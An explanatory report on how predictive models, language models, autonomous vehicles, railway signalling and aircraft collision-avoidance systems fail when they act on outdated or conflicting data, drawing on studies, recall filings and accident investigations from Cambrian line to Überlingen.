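Later work suggests that retraining does not always do harm. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed. Its developers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its mean AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. The results probably differ from Vaid's because nobody was using these predictions to change the outcome. Retraining can help a model adjust to changed conditions, but when people act on the model's alerts, the new training data can also include the effects of those actions.

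The same effects can mislead staff who monitor a model. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model and simulated doctors who treated more of the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured AUROC fell sharply, even though the model had not become worse. A hospital that mistook this decline for a fault in the model might replace a model that was saving lives.

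The researchers propose estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example with 100 patients, the 20 observed deaths and 20 prevented deaths add up to the original risk of 40%. Their method recovered the true performance in simulations, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, for reasons the records don't capture, the treatment will look less effective than it is, and no statistical test can rule this out.

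Hospitals could instead withhold the model's output from a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data on care without the model, partly because many hospitals, especially in the UK, cannot record which treatments were given because of a score. But in the example, a hold-out set of 10 patients would have about four deaths instead of two, and would be too small for a reliable estimate.

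Balcarcel and colleagues discuss models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. In the example, such a model would show a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it, which would remove the apparent conflict. Researchers would ideally build one with data from randomised trials, which few hospitals have.

None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a conflict between two predictive models. The figures from Vaid and from Ansari and colleagues come from simulations, and the ECMO case is an illustration. Real deployments provide good evidence of drift, but the studies by Kolla and Kopanitsa did not test whether one model had corrupted another's data. The lack of documented harm is only weak reassurance, because a hospital could hardly recognise such a case without a record of which alerts each doctor saw and acted on.

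### Language models and superseded medical advice

Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, can also repeat knowledge that has gone out of date since their training text was written. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 the evidence supported a possible small benefit.

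The researchers asked eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Depending on the model, between 32% and 41% of answers matched the outdated verdict, including 39.4% for GPT-4o, 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 32.2% for Llama 3.3. With three possible answers, random guessing would match the old verdict about a third of the time. Always answering "insufficient" would match it 46% of the time, because that was the old verdict on 237 of the questions. Six of the eight models agreed better with the old verdicts than with the new ones, though mostly by small margins. A plausible cause is that older Cochrane reviews, having had longer to spread across the web, appear more often in training data than recent ones, as they did in the public training data of one model, OLMo 2.

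One possible solution is to give the model the current guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested this approach in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), using 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked them to update the recommendation. GPT-5, another language model, judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included every relevant part of the revision. The table gives the results for five of the models.

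| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of the 14 models, but about one in twelve of its answers was clinically wrong. Incomplete answers are not always dangerous, since some omit only a minor detail. Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some kinds, so these proportions may not hold for the whole set. GPT-5 helped to build the test and also judged whether answers were complete, but the clinicians were slightly stricter than GPT-5 about completeness.

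Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers retained superseded content, and many of the other failures were omissions or partial updates. Explicitly telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with superseded content to 4.3% but did not measurably increase the share of complete answers. Old content remained most often when a guideline modified existing advice. It appeared in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the guideline had added something new.

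Suppose a revised guideline restricts a drug to patients under 75. A hospital updates its alert rule and gives the new guideline to a language model that advises doctors, but the model recommends the drug without mentioning the age limit. The rule and the model agree for a 60-year-old, but for an 80-year-old the model recommends a drug that the rule warns against. An analyst who checked would find that both had the latest guideline.

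## Why do road vehicles disagree with their maps and with each other?

An automated vehicle supplements its cameras and laser scanners with a stored HD map of the whole route, because the sensors cannot see round a corner or through a lorry. *Online Map Validation for Autonomous Driving* (Fabris, Drost and colleagues, 2019) compares the map to an extra sensor that traffic never blocks, but whose information may be days or weeks old. The researchers, most of whom worked for BMW, point out that Munich had 20,000 construction sites in 2012, any of which could have altered a road.

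### How a vehicle uses its map

The vehicle must first locate itself. Satellite positioning is accurate only to within a few metres, too coarse to tell one lane from the next. Software therefore compares the lane lines and kerbs its sensors detect with those on the map, and adjusts the estimated position until they match. The planning module can then get information from the map that the sensors cannot supply, such as the course of the lane beyond the next bend or which turns are legal. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) describes one way to use a map as legal "rails" for the vehicle to follow.

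Suppose a road is 9 metres wide and has three lanes, with lines 3 and 6 metres from the kerb. A road crew repaints it as two lanes, with a single line at 4.5 metres. A vehicle with the old map plans to drive down the centre of the middle lane, which is now where the new line runs. Its cameras detect that line, so its planning module receives conflicting lane positions from the map and the cameras, even if no person ever sees the conflict.

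An old map can also make the vehicle misjudge its position, because the software may try to match a line on the map that is no longer on the road. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that separates map elements that still match the road from outdated ones. Using only the matching elements to calculate the vehicle's position reduced the average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

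### How often roads change

Lambert and Hays measured how often maps go out of date, using five months of data from the test fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company. They divided each city's map into squares 30 metres across and counted the squares in which a lane or crosswalk had changed. In Pittsburgh, about 7 in every 1,000 squares changed, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto. The figures cover city streets that the fleet visited at least five times, and exclude highways.

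At any given moment, a vehicle had about a 0.0055% chance, or 1 in 18,000, of encountering a changed square. If a vehicle crosses one square every 30 metres, it will meet a change about every 540 kilometres. A private car would rarely meet one, but a large robotaxi fleet would meet many every day.

The same rarity makes it hard to build software that detects changes, because developers have few real examples to train it on. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving and found enough changes for 200 recordings, each 30 to 90 seconds long. Three panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described the changes. The researchers published these recordings with 800 others in which the map was correct. They kept all the real changes for testing and trained their software on artificial ones. They made these by altering correct maps in six ways, such as deleting a crosswalk or adding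 a bicycle lane.

### How well software detects a change

The most accurate detector in *Trust, but Verify* compares three images of the same scene: the front camera's image, a drawing of the map from the camera's position, and a version of the camera image in which a separate program has labelled the road, lane markings and crosswalks. Laser measurements help to remove from the drawing any line hidden by a building or another vehicle, so that the detector does not treat a hidden line as a missing one. A neural network then classifies the map and the scene as matching or not.

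Lambert and Hays scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on changed and unchanged scenes, so guessing would score 50%. Their best detector scored 84% on artificial changes but only 73% on real ones, counting only changes that the front camera could see. In the test on real changes, it recognised 72% of the changed scenes and 74% of the unchanged ones. They concluded that it was far from accurate enough to use in a vehicle.

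Because real changes are rare, nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false. In 18,000 squares, a vehicle would meet about one real change, which the detector would have a 72% chance of catching. If the detector wrongly flagged 26% of the other squares, it would also raise about 4,700 false alarms. A fleet could reduce that number by waiting until several vehicles had reported the same change, but until then each vehicle would still use the old map.

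Du and colleagues later tested how well RTMap detected added or removed crosswalks in the same collection. It recognised only 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones, compared with 40.0% and 68.2% for the 2021 method. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 73%.

Results on real roads are weak partly because the artificial changes are too simple. When a city adds a lane, the neighbouring lanes and their markings usually change too, but a script may alter only one item. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt instead edited the maps by hand to give each stretch of road a plausible older version. They trained one model on these maps and another on scripted changes, then compared each model's accuracy on its own kind of artificial change with its accuracy on real changes. The gap was 36.0 percentage points for the model trained on scripted changes and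 3.5 for the one trained on hand-edited maps.

A smaller gap means developers can rely more on their test results, but the model may still perform poorly. The most detailed version of the *ArgoTweak* model also redrew the map, scoring 78.5 out of 100 for elements that had not changed and 14.0 for those that had.

Detecting a change does not repair the map. *SceneEdited* identifies a gap between methods that find changes and methods that update the stored map. RTMap tries to close this gap by sending each vehicle's observations to a central server, which merges them into a new map for the next vehicle. On straight roads, the map's score rose from 45.6 on the second pass to 57.6 on the third. RTMap cannot yet distinguish a permanent change from a temporary obstruction, although repeated passes gradually remove temporary items from the map.

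### When software relies too much on the old map

Some newer systems give both the map and the sensor data to a neural network, which produces a single corrected map, instead of choosing between them. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, Bateman, Xu and colleagues at Nuro, a self-driving company, tested how well this works on real road changes. They gave their models a map from 2020 and sensor data from late 2023 for 1,240 scenes in which the road had changed in between.

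A model trained only on correct maps learned to copy the map and ignore the sensors. It still scored 82.4 out of 100, because most of each scene had stayed the same. The best model, trained on deliberately distorted maps, scored 86.5. It updated the map for small changes, such as a new driveway or kerb, but largely reproduced the old map where the city had built a new road or added a median to a junction.

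In such a system, the conflict can disappear before any other part of the vehicle detects it. The planning module receives one map, with no indication that the cameras recorded something different.

A very incomplete map can be worse than no map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested a network that combines sensor data with an ordinary navigation map, which has less detail than an HD map. The network sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors had detected, because the map lacked them. When the researchers randomly removed more than 70% of the map's lines, the network performed worse than it did without a map. Removing 10% of the lines during training made the network more robust, with little loss of accuracy when the map was complete.

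Old maps are still worth keeping because old images can help a vehicle keep track of the road's layout when its sensors fail. *ReSMap* (2026) used satellite images taken several years before or after the test drives. With all seven cameras switched off, a model that also used the satellite images scored 46.9 out of 100 for mapping the road, compared with 0.2 for a model that relied on cameras alone. The satellite images don't show the traffic a vehicle will meet, however.

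### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

Starting in early April 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct their software, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

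Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A map made before the roadworks would still list the ramp as open, but Waymo did not give an outdated map as the cause.

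Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so an up-to-date list of them could have warned the vehicles even when their software failed to recognise the signs. The filing's description of the defect does not cover whether Waymo's maps included the closures.

The problem returned in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis from state freeways after three of them separately drove into construction zones near Burlingame. Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, although The Machine Record cites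 a report of 3,871. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

In an earlier recall, maps were a remedy rather than the cause. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. The software had the right information but responded badly to it. Motor1 reports that Waymo then updated its maps to restrict where the vehicles could drive in bad weather.

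None of these filings lists an outdated map as a cause. Most research on map changes also doesn't cover these closures. Lambert and Hays excluded temporary closures from their collection because they expected the software that recognises cones and barriers to handle them. In the Waymo incidents, that kind of recognition sometimes failed.

### Two speed limits in one car

Similar disagreements can occur in ordinary cars. The EU's 2019 General Safety Regulation has required intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the speed limit, in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers may obtain the limit from a camera that reads road signs, roadside signals, an electronic map or a combination of these. Drivers can exceed the displayed limit or switch the system off, but it comes back on when the car restarts.

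Suppose a town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, and a car's map still has the old figure. If the camera reads the new sign, the system must choose between two limits. If a parked van hides the sign, the system has only the map's limit, so it doesn't warn a driver travelling at 45 km/h.

The camera can also be wrong. On a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, it may read a 60 km/h sign that applies only to the exit lane. A rule that always favoured the camera would give the wrong limit here, even though it would give the right one in the town.

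EU test rules from 2021 require the system to determine the correct speed limit for more than 90% of the total distance of a test drive, and for more than 80% of the distance on each type of road. A car that only just passed, and did equally well in everyday use, would have the wrong limit for nearly 1,500 of the 15,000 kilometres a driver might cover in a year. Some of those errors would produce needless warnings, which give drivers a reason to switch the system off.

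### Old messages from other vehicles

Vehicles can also send each other their positions or the objects their sensors have detected. This is called cooperative perception, and it can reveal a car hidden behind a lorry or round a corner. But every message is out of date by the time it arrives, because it takes time to process the sensor data and deliver the result over the network.

Suppose a message contains the position of a car travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. If the message is 0.3 seconds old, the car has since moved 7.5 metres. A typical car is about 4.5 metres long, so the reported position and the real one do not overlap. If the receiving vehicle's own sensors also detect the car, its software may record two cars, one close behind the other.

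The receiver can correct much of this error if the message includes the car's speed and the time of measurement. It multiplies the speed by the time since the measurement and moves the reported position forward by that distance. This works well while the car keeps a steady speed, but if the driver brakes hard just after the measurement, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, the corrected position will be too far forward. The table gives the size of each error. Overlap is the length that the reported and real positions share, as a proportion of the total length they cover.

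| Age of message | Error without correction | Overlap without correction | Error after correction, if the car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 seconds | 0.75 m | 71% | Less than 0.01 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.5 m | 29% | 0.04 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 7.5 m | None | 0.36 m |
| 1 second | 25 m | None | 4 m |

The correction also requires the two vehicles' clocks to agree. If the sender's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead, a message that is 0.3 seconds old will appear new, and the receiver will not correct the 7.5-metre error. A time-out would not reject the message either, since it depends on the same clocks.

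In *V2X-ViT* (2022), Xu, Xiang and colleagues used simulated traffic to measure how imperfect messages between vehicles affect detection. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted outline of a vehicle overlapped the real one by at least 70%. A vehicle that used only its own sensors scored about 40 out of 100. When vehicles exchanged lists of detected objects without delay or error, the score rose to 62. The researchers then delayed the messages by 0.1 seconds and added small random errors to the vehicles' positions and headings. The score fell to 31, lower than that of a vehicle using only its own sensors.

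The researchers' own method, designed to cope with delay, fell only from 71 to 61 under the same conditions and still performed much better than the vehicle working alone. The test combined delays with position errors, so these figures do not isolate the effect of delay.

### Why the Volvo's emergency brakes were off in Tempe

Two systems in one vehicle can also conflict even when all their data is current. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving.

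The US National Transportation Safety Board gives two reasons for this arrangement in its 2019 report on the crash. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, which created a high risk of each system misreading the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize braking commands if both systems sent them. Uber avoided the conflict by disabling one of the systems, which removed an independent check on the other.

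According to the same report, Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) before hitting her in the other three.

The car lacked a rule for which system's braking took precedence. No map, message or stored record in this arrangement was out of date. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on while Uber's system drove.

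## What have rail and air incidents shown about contradictory systems?

Railways and airlines have relied on automated protection for decades, and official investigators often publish long technical reports when it fails. Some of these reports trace how an outdated value passed from one computer to the next, in more detail than the robotaxi recall filings give.

### How trains on the Cambrian line lost their speed restrictions

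Trains on the Cambrian Coast line in west Wales have run without trackside signals since 2011. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train permission to travel along a stretch of line up to a certain speed. A screen in the cab displays that speed, and equipment on the train enforces it. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how this system stopped sending some of the speed limits.

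In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. If a train comes into view 200 metres from a crossing, it arrives in 24 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

Signallers entered these restrictions at a terminal, and a server stored them and sent them to the radio block centre. A restart erased the temporary restrictions from the centre's memory but not the permanent speed limits, so the server had to send the temporary ones again after every restart.

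Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train requested a section of track that the train had already given up and the radio block centre had since allocated to another train. The radio block centre detected the conflict and restarted itself, as designed. No train had permission to move during the restart, which was a safe state. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, so the staff had an established routine. Before letting trains move again, the signallers had to check that the restrictions on the terminal matched a printed list. The terminal displayed all seven as loaded, although the radio block centre held none of them, and the staff resumed normal service at about 23:19.

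Passenger services started at 07:17 the next morning. The drivers of the first three trains reported no problem. At about 10:02, the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h as it approached a level crossing. Nobody was hurt. The driver then reported a fault in the information on his cab display, and a technician found that the restrictions were not reaching any train.

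### Why the signallers saw green flags

The server's software consisted of several smaller programs, called threads. One communicated with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. A third, the Operation thread, passed the restrictions between these two and compared those the signallers had entered with those in the radio block centre. The terminal marked a restriction with green flags if they matched and red flags if they didn't.

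The Operation thread had stopped, so after the restart it sent no restrictions to the radio block centre and no updates to the terminal. Its designers had programmed it to update the terminal only when something changed, so the terminal looked the same whether the thread had stopped or nothing had changed. The terminal kept showing the green flags from before the restart. The software also wrongly activated the button that signallers pressed to resume service.

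No alarm sounded because the alarms covered only the connections at each end, and nothing monitored the Operation thread. The two working threads exchanged messages with the terminal and the radio block centre every half second. A break in either connection would have triggered an alarm, but neither broke. The European standard for rail communication treats a late message as a hazard, but these messages arrived on time with outdated contents.

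There were two small clues to the fault. The words "unknown exception" would have appeared briefly on a screen inside an equipment cabinet, in a room where nobody normally works. The flags would also have reappeared all at once, already green, as they did in laboratory tests of this fault. After a normal restart, they reappear one by one as the server reloads each restriction. Signallers had not been told to watch the flags return, and neither their training nor the manual covered the error message.

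The terminal listed all seven restrictions that should have been in force, but its record of which ones the radio block centre held was out of date. That record was nearly eleven hours old by the time the fourth train reached the level crossing. The signallers had no sign of the conflict, because the only screen they could check showed the old data.

European rules required speed data to meet the highest of four safety levels, but the supplier, Ansaldo STS, had built the server only to the second. The designers relied on signallers to make up the difference by comparing the terminal with the printed list. This check could work only if the terminal got its information independently of the process that loaded the restrictions. But both depended on the Operation thread, so the failure that removed the restrictions also kept the terminal from showing that they were missing.

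Separately from the signalling system, the drivers received weekly printed notices of temporary restrictions, and they had to report any restrictions missing from the cab display. Three of the four drivers reported nothing. RAIB points out that railway staff rely heavily on the cab display, which may override what they remember from a notice. The notices are still useful as a backup, but the incident gives little reason to depend on them.

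### What stopped the software, and how engineers fixed it

RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the Operation thread. The database held two versions of each restriction, and both were supposed to carry the same label. One gave the restriction's position in kilometres, and the other gave its distance from a transponder on the track. If the labels differed, the thread could not match the two versions and stopped. Engineers at Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, reproduced the failure this way on a replica of the system.

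A restart on 27 September had reloaded every restriction correctly, so any corruption must have happened after that. The thread would then have stopped when the server next reset and read the corrupted data. Trains would still have received the right speeds, because the radio block centre already had them in its memory. The fault could have been present for up to three weeks before the restart on 19 October exposed it. RAIB could not prove this, because staff deleted the database and overwrote the server's log while trying to restore the service.

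The technician restarted the radio block centre at 10:11, but the restrictions did not reload. After several more attempts, the technician called the supplier's support engineer at 11:51. By then, signallers and drivers were using spoken and written instructions to run the trains. At one point the flags were green while a test train received no restrictions, so staff could finally see the contradiction. They cleared the database, re-entered the restrictions by hand and sent out another test train at reduced speed. Its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

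Several organisations had missed the weakness before the line opened. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements for colleagues in Spain, but did not state that the terminal needed a separate data path. The hazard log included a requirement that the terminal's data match the radio block centre's, but the relevant test did not cover a stopped thread. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for evidence of a full safety assessment of the server and accepted a review by the French railway SNCF of a high-speed line that was to use a similar system.

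That line's engineers later changed their design to store temporary restrictions in permanent memory, so that maintenance staff would not have to confirm them after each restart. The change also happened to remove the weakness, but the documents for the Cambrian line described the earlier design. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the display.

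After the incident, the control centre first required staff to enter every restriction by hand after a restart and to run a test train. It later replaced these steps with a second restart and a check against a separate data log, and maintenance staff began checking daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, reports a lasting fix, in which the radio block centre keeps temporary restrictions in permanent memory. The new version has been in use since May 2022, and tests showed that it had eliminated this failure. The regulator's confidence in the software rests mainly on the supplier's compliance with development standards, because testing can't cover every condition.

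Stewart also includes a response from HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel. If the signallers' control system there restarts, it loads its information from the equipment that controls the track, so the display matches what is in force. If the track equipment restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area. By contrast, when the Cambrian radio block centre's list of restrictions was empty, it let trains run as if none were in force. The VA's order checks had the same weakness when a prescription was missing from the repository.

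Keeping the restrictions in permanent memory removes one way of losing them, but a different fault could still cause a mismatch between a display and the equipment behind it. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, drew the broader lesson that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the people who need to know.

### Two collisions, in Wenzhou and Hong Kong

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people. The State Council's investigation report, published that December, found that lightning had blown a fuse in equipment that collected data on whether sections of track were occupied. The train control computer at Wenzhou South station kept using the last data from before the failure, when the section where the crash later happened was empty. A train then stopped in that section, but the computer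 still treated it as clear and let the next train approach.

This case closely fits the definition of stale data. The record was correct until the first train arrived. A time-out could have made the computer treat the section as occupied once updates stopped. Station staff knew from radio contact that the first train was in difficulty. They warned the second driver less than a minute before the collision, too late for him to stop.

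The Hong Kong collision is a weaker example of a conflict caused by outdated data. On 18 March 2019, two trains without passengers collided near Central station during an overnight test of a new signalling system. Engineers were practising a switch to a third computer, which would take over if the main computer and its first backup both failed. In July, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong, reported that a programming error had prevented the third computer from recreating the data it needed to keep trains apart at a crossover, so it let both trains enter.

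The third computer's data was incomplete rather than old, so a limit on the data's age would not have helped. The collision resembles the Cambrian incident, in which a restart also left a computer without a safety restriction. In Hong Kong, the data in the computer that had been in charge contradicted the data in the one that replaced it, and nobody could compare the two before the trains collided. Checking that the third computer had complete crossover data before it took control could have prevented the collision.

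### The Boeing 787's check for old data

Aircraft designers use a time-out to keep old values off the pilots' displays. On a Boeing 787, a shared data network carries airspeed, altitude, engine readings and other essential flight data, and a monitoring function checks the age of the messages.

In March 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, warned that this function might stop working if an aircraft stayed powered on for 51 days. If a network switch also failed, the pilots and the aircraft's systems might not detect that messages were out of date, and the displays could show wrong values as valid, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

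If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and its altitude reading stops updating, the display will be 500 feet too low after 20 seconds. A working monitor allows the system to reject the old reading, which otherwise looks like any other altitude on the screen.

The FAA lists several possible consequences. Both pilots could see misleading readings of altitude or attitude (the tilt of the aircraft's nose and wings). They could also see a misleading airspeed and, at the same time, lose the warning for flying too slowly or too fast. Readings for both engines could be wrong. If both pilots' displays show the same wrong value, comparing them will not expose the error, as with the two systems that shared an old medication list.

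The directive required airlines to switch the aircraft's electrical power off and on at set intervals. The FAA estimated that each cycle would take an hour's work and cost $85 per aircraft, with 196 affected aircraft registered in the United States. It considered the danger serious enough to issue the rule without first seeking public comment, and described the measure as interim.

The directive was prompted by a report of the fault and does not describe a flight on which pilots saw old data, so it is evidence of a hazard, not of an accident. It also shows that a time-out needs its own monitoring, because its failure can go unnoticed as long as the data is fresh. A restart restored the missing protection on the 787, but on the Cambrian line a restart removed it.

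### How TCAS tells pilots to climb or descend

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. If that fails, large aircraft have a last defence on board, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to Kuchar and Drumm's *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), TCAS sends a radio signal once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It works out their distance from how long each reply takes, then projects its own aircraft's path and theirs forward in straight lines.

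If TCAS predicts a collision within about 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an order, called a resolution advisory, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The order concerns only vertical movement, because TCAS can't measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough to choose between a left and a right turn. The pilots switch off the autopilot and carry out the order themselves.

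TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by calculating which would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft. The calculation is based on the pilot taking five seconds to react and then climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation, so an aircraft already descending may only need to descend more slowly.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their orders by radio. If both select a climb, the unit with the lower identification number keeps its selection and the other switches to a descent. Both units can apply this precedence rule instantly, without determining which has better data.

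TCAS data can also be slightly out of date. The system updates its data only once a second and smooths out irregularities, so its estimates lag behind a sudden manoeuvre. It withholds an order if its estimate of the other aircraft's path is too uncertain. If the situation worsens after an order, it can call for a faster climb or descent or, under some conditions, reverse the order. A reversal is risky because only a few seconds may remain, and a slow response could bring the aircraft closer together. TCAS also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

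### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs their last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

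The controller was working alone while his colleague rested, an arrangement the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance that night had also disabled the visual collision warning on his radar screen. He noticed too late that the aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and ordered the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. He had no display of TCAS orders, so he could not know that TCAS told the Boeing to descend as well, seven seconds after he began speaking.

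| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev to descend | Captain tells the pilot at the controls to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | Begins to descend as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order to descend | Captain acknowledges it | Continues to descend |
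| 21:35:10 | | Continues to descend | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Continues to descend | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb | Continues to descend |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing | Collides with the Tupolev |

The Tupolev's crew heard both orders. Three seconds after TCAS ordered the climb, the copilot pointed it out. The captain, who was an instructor on this flight, replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot flying the plane then pulled back on the control column, and for a moment the rate of descent stopped increasing. The controller repeated his order a second later, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

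The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock position, ahead and to the right. It was actually to the left, where the crew had been following it on their TCAS display. The captain asked where it was, and the copilot answered that it was on the left. The controller's mistake may have made it harder for the crew to decide which source to trust.

The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS order to descend. They reported their descent to the controller 23 seconds after the order, 13 seconds before the collision. Both aircraft had descended more than 1,000 feet when they collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

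The aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its orders. If both crews had reacted as TCAS assumes, one aircraft would have climbed about 740 feet in that time and the other would have descended the same distance, so they would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. Moving only the Tupolev might also have prevented the collision if the controller had acted earlier and the Boeing had stayed level. Instead, both aircraft descended because the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS.

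The two TCAS units had little outdated data. The controller's order became outdated because it depended on the Boeing staying at 36,000 feet, and he repeated it after the Boeing had begun to descend. But the larger problem was that there was no agreement about which instruction should take precedence, as with the two braking systems in the Tempe crash. The Tupolev's crew had little time to settle the conflict, which lasted until the collision.

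Following the latest order would not have saved the crew. TCAS issued a command to climb at 21:34:56, but seven seconds later the controller repeated his order to descend, which remained the most recent instruction for 21 seconds. TCAS then issued a command to climb faster, only eight seconds before the collision.

### Why TCAS now takes precedence

The BFU found that the rules on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The instructions that national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer based on them had the same faults. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's procedures differently. However, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie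 avialinii 2937*, on a website for pilots, crews who learned to use TCAS in the United States had always put its orders above the controller's.

ICAO clarified its procedures in November 2003. A pilot who receives a TCAS order must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre opposite to the order. Once the crew reports the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over. Pilots still do not follow every TCAS order.

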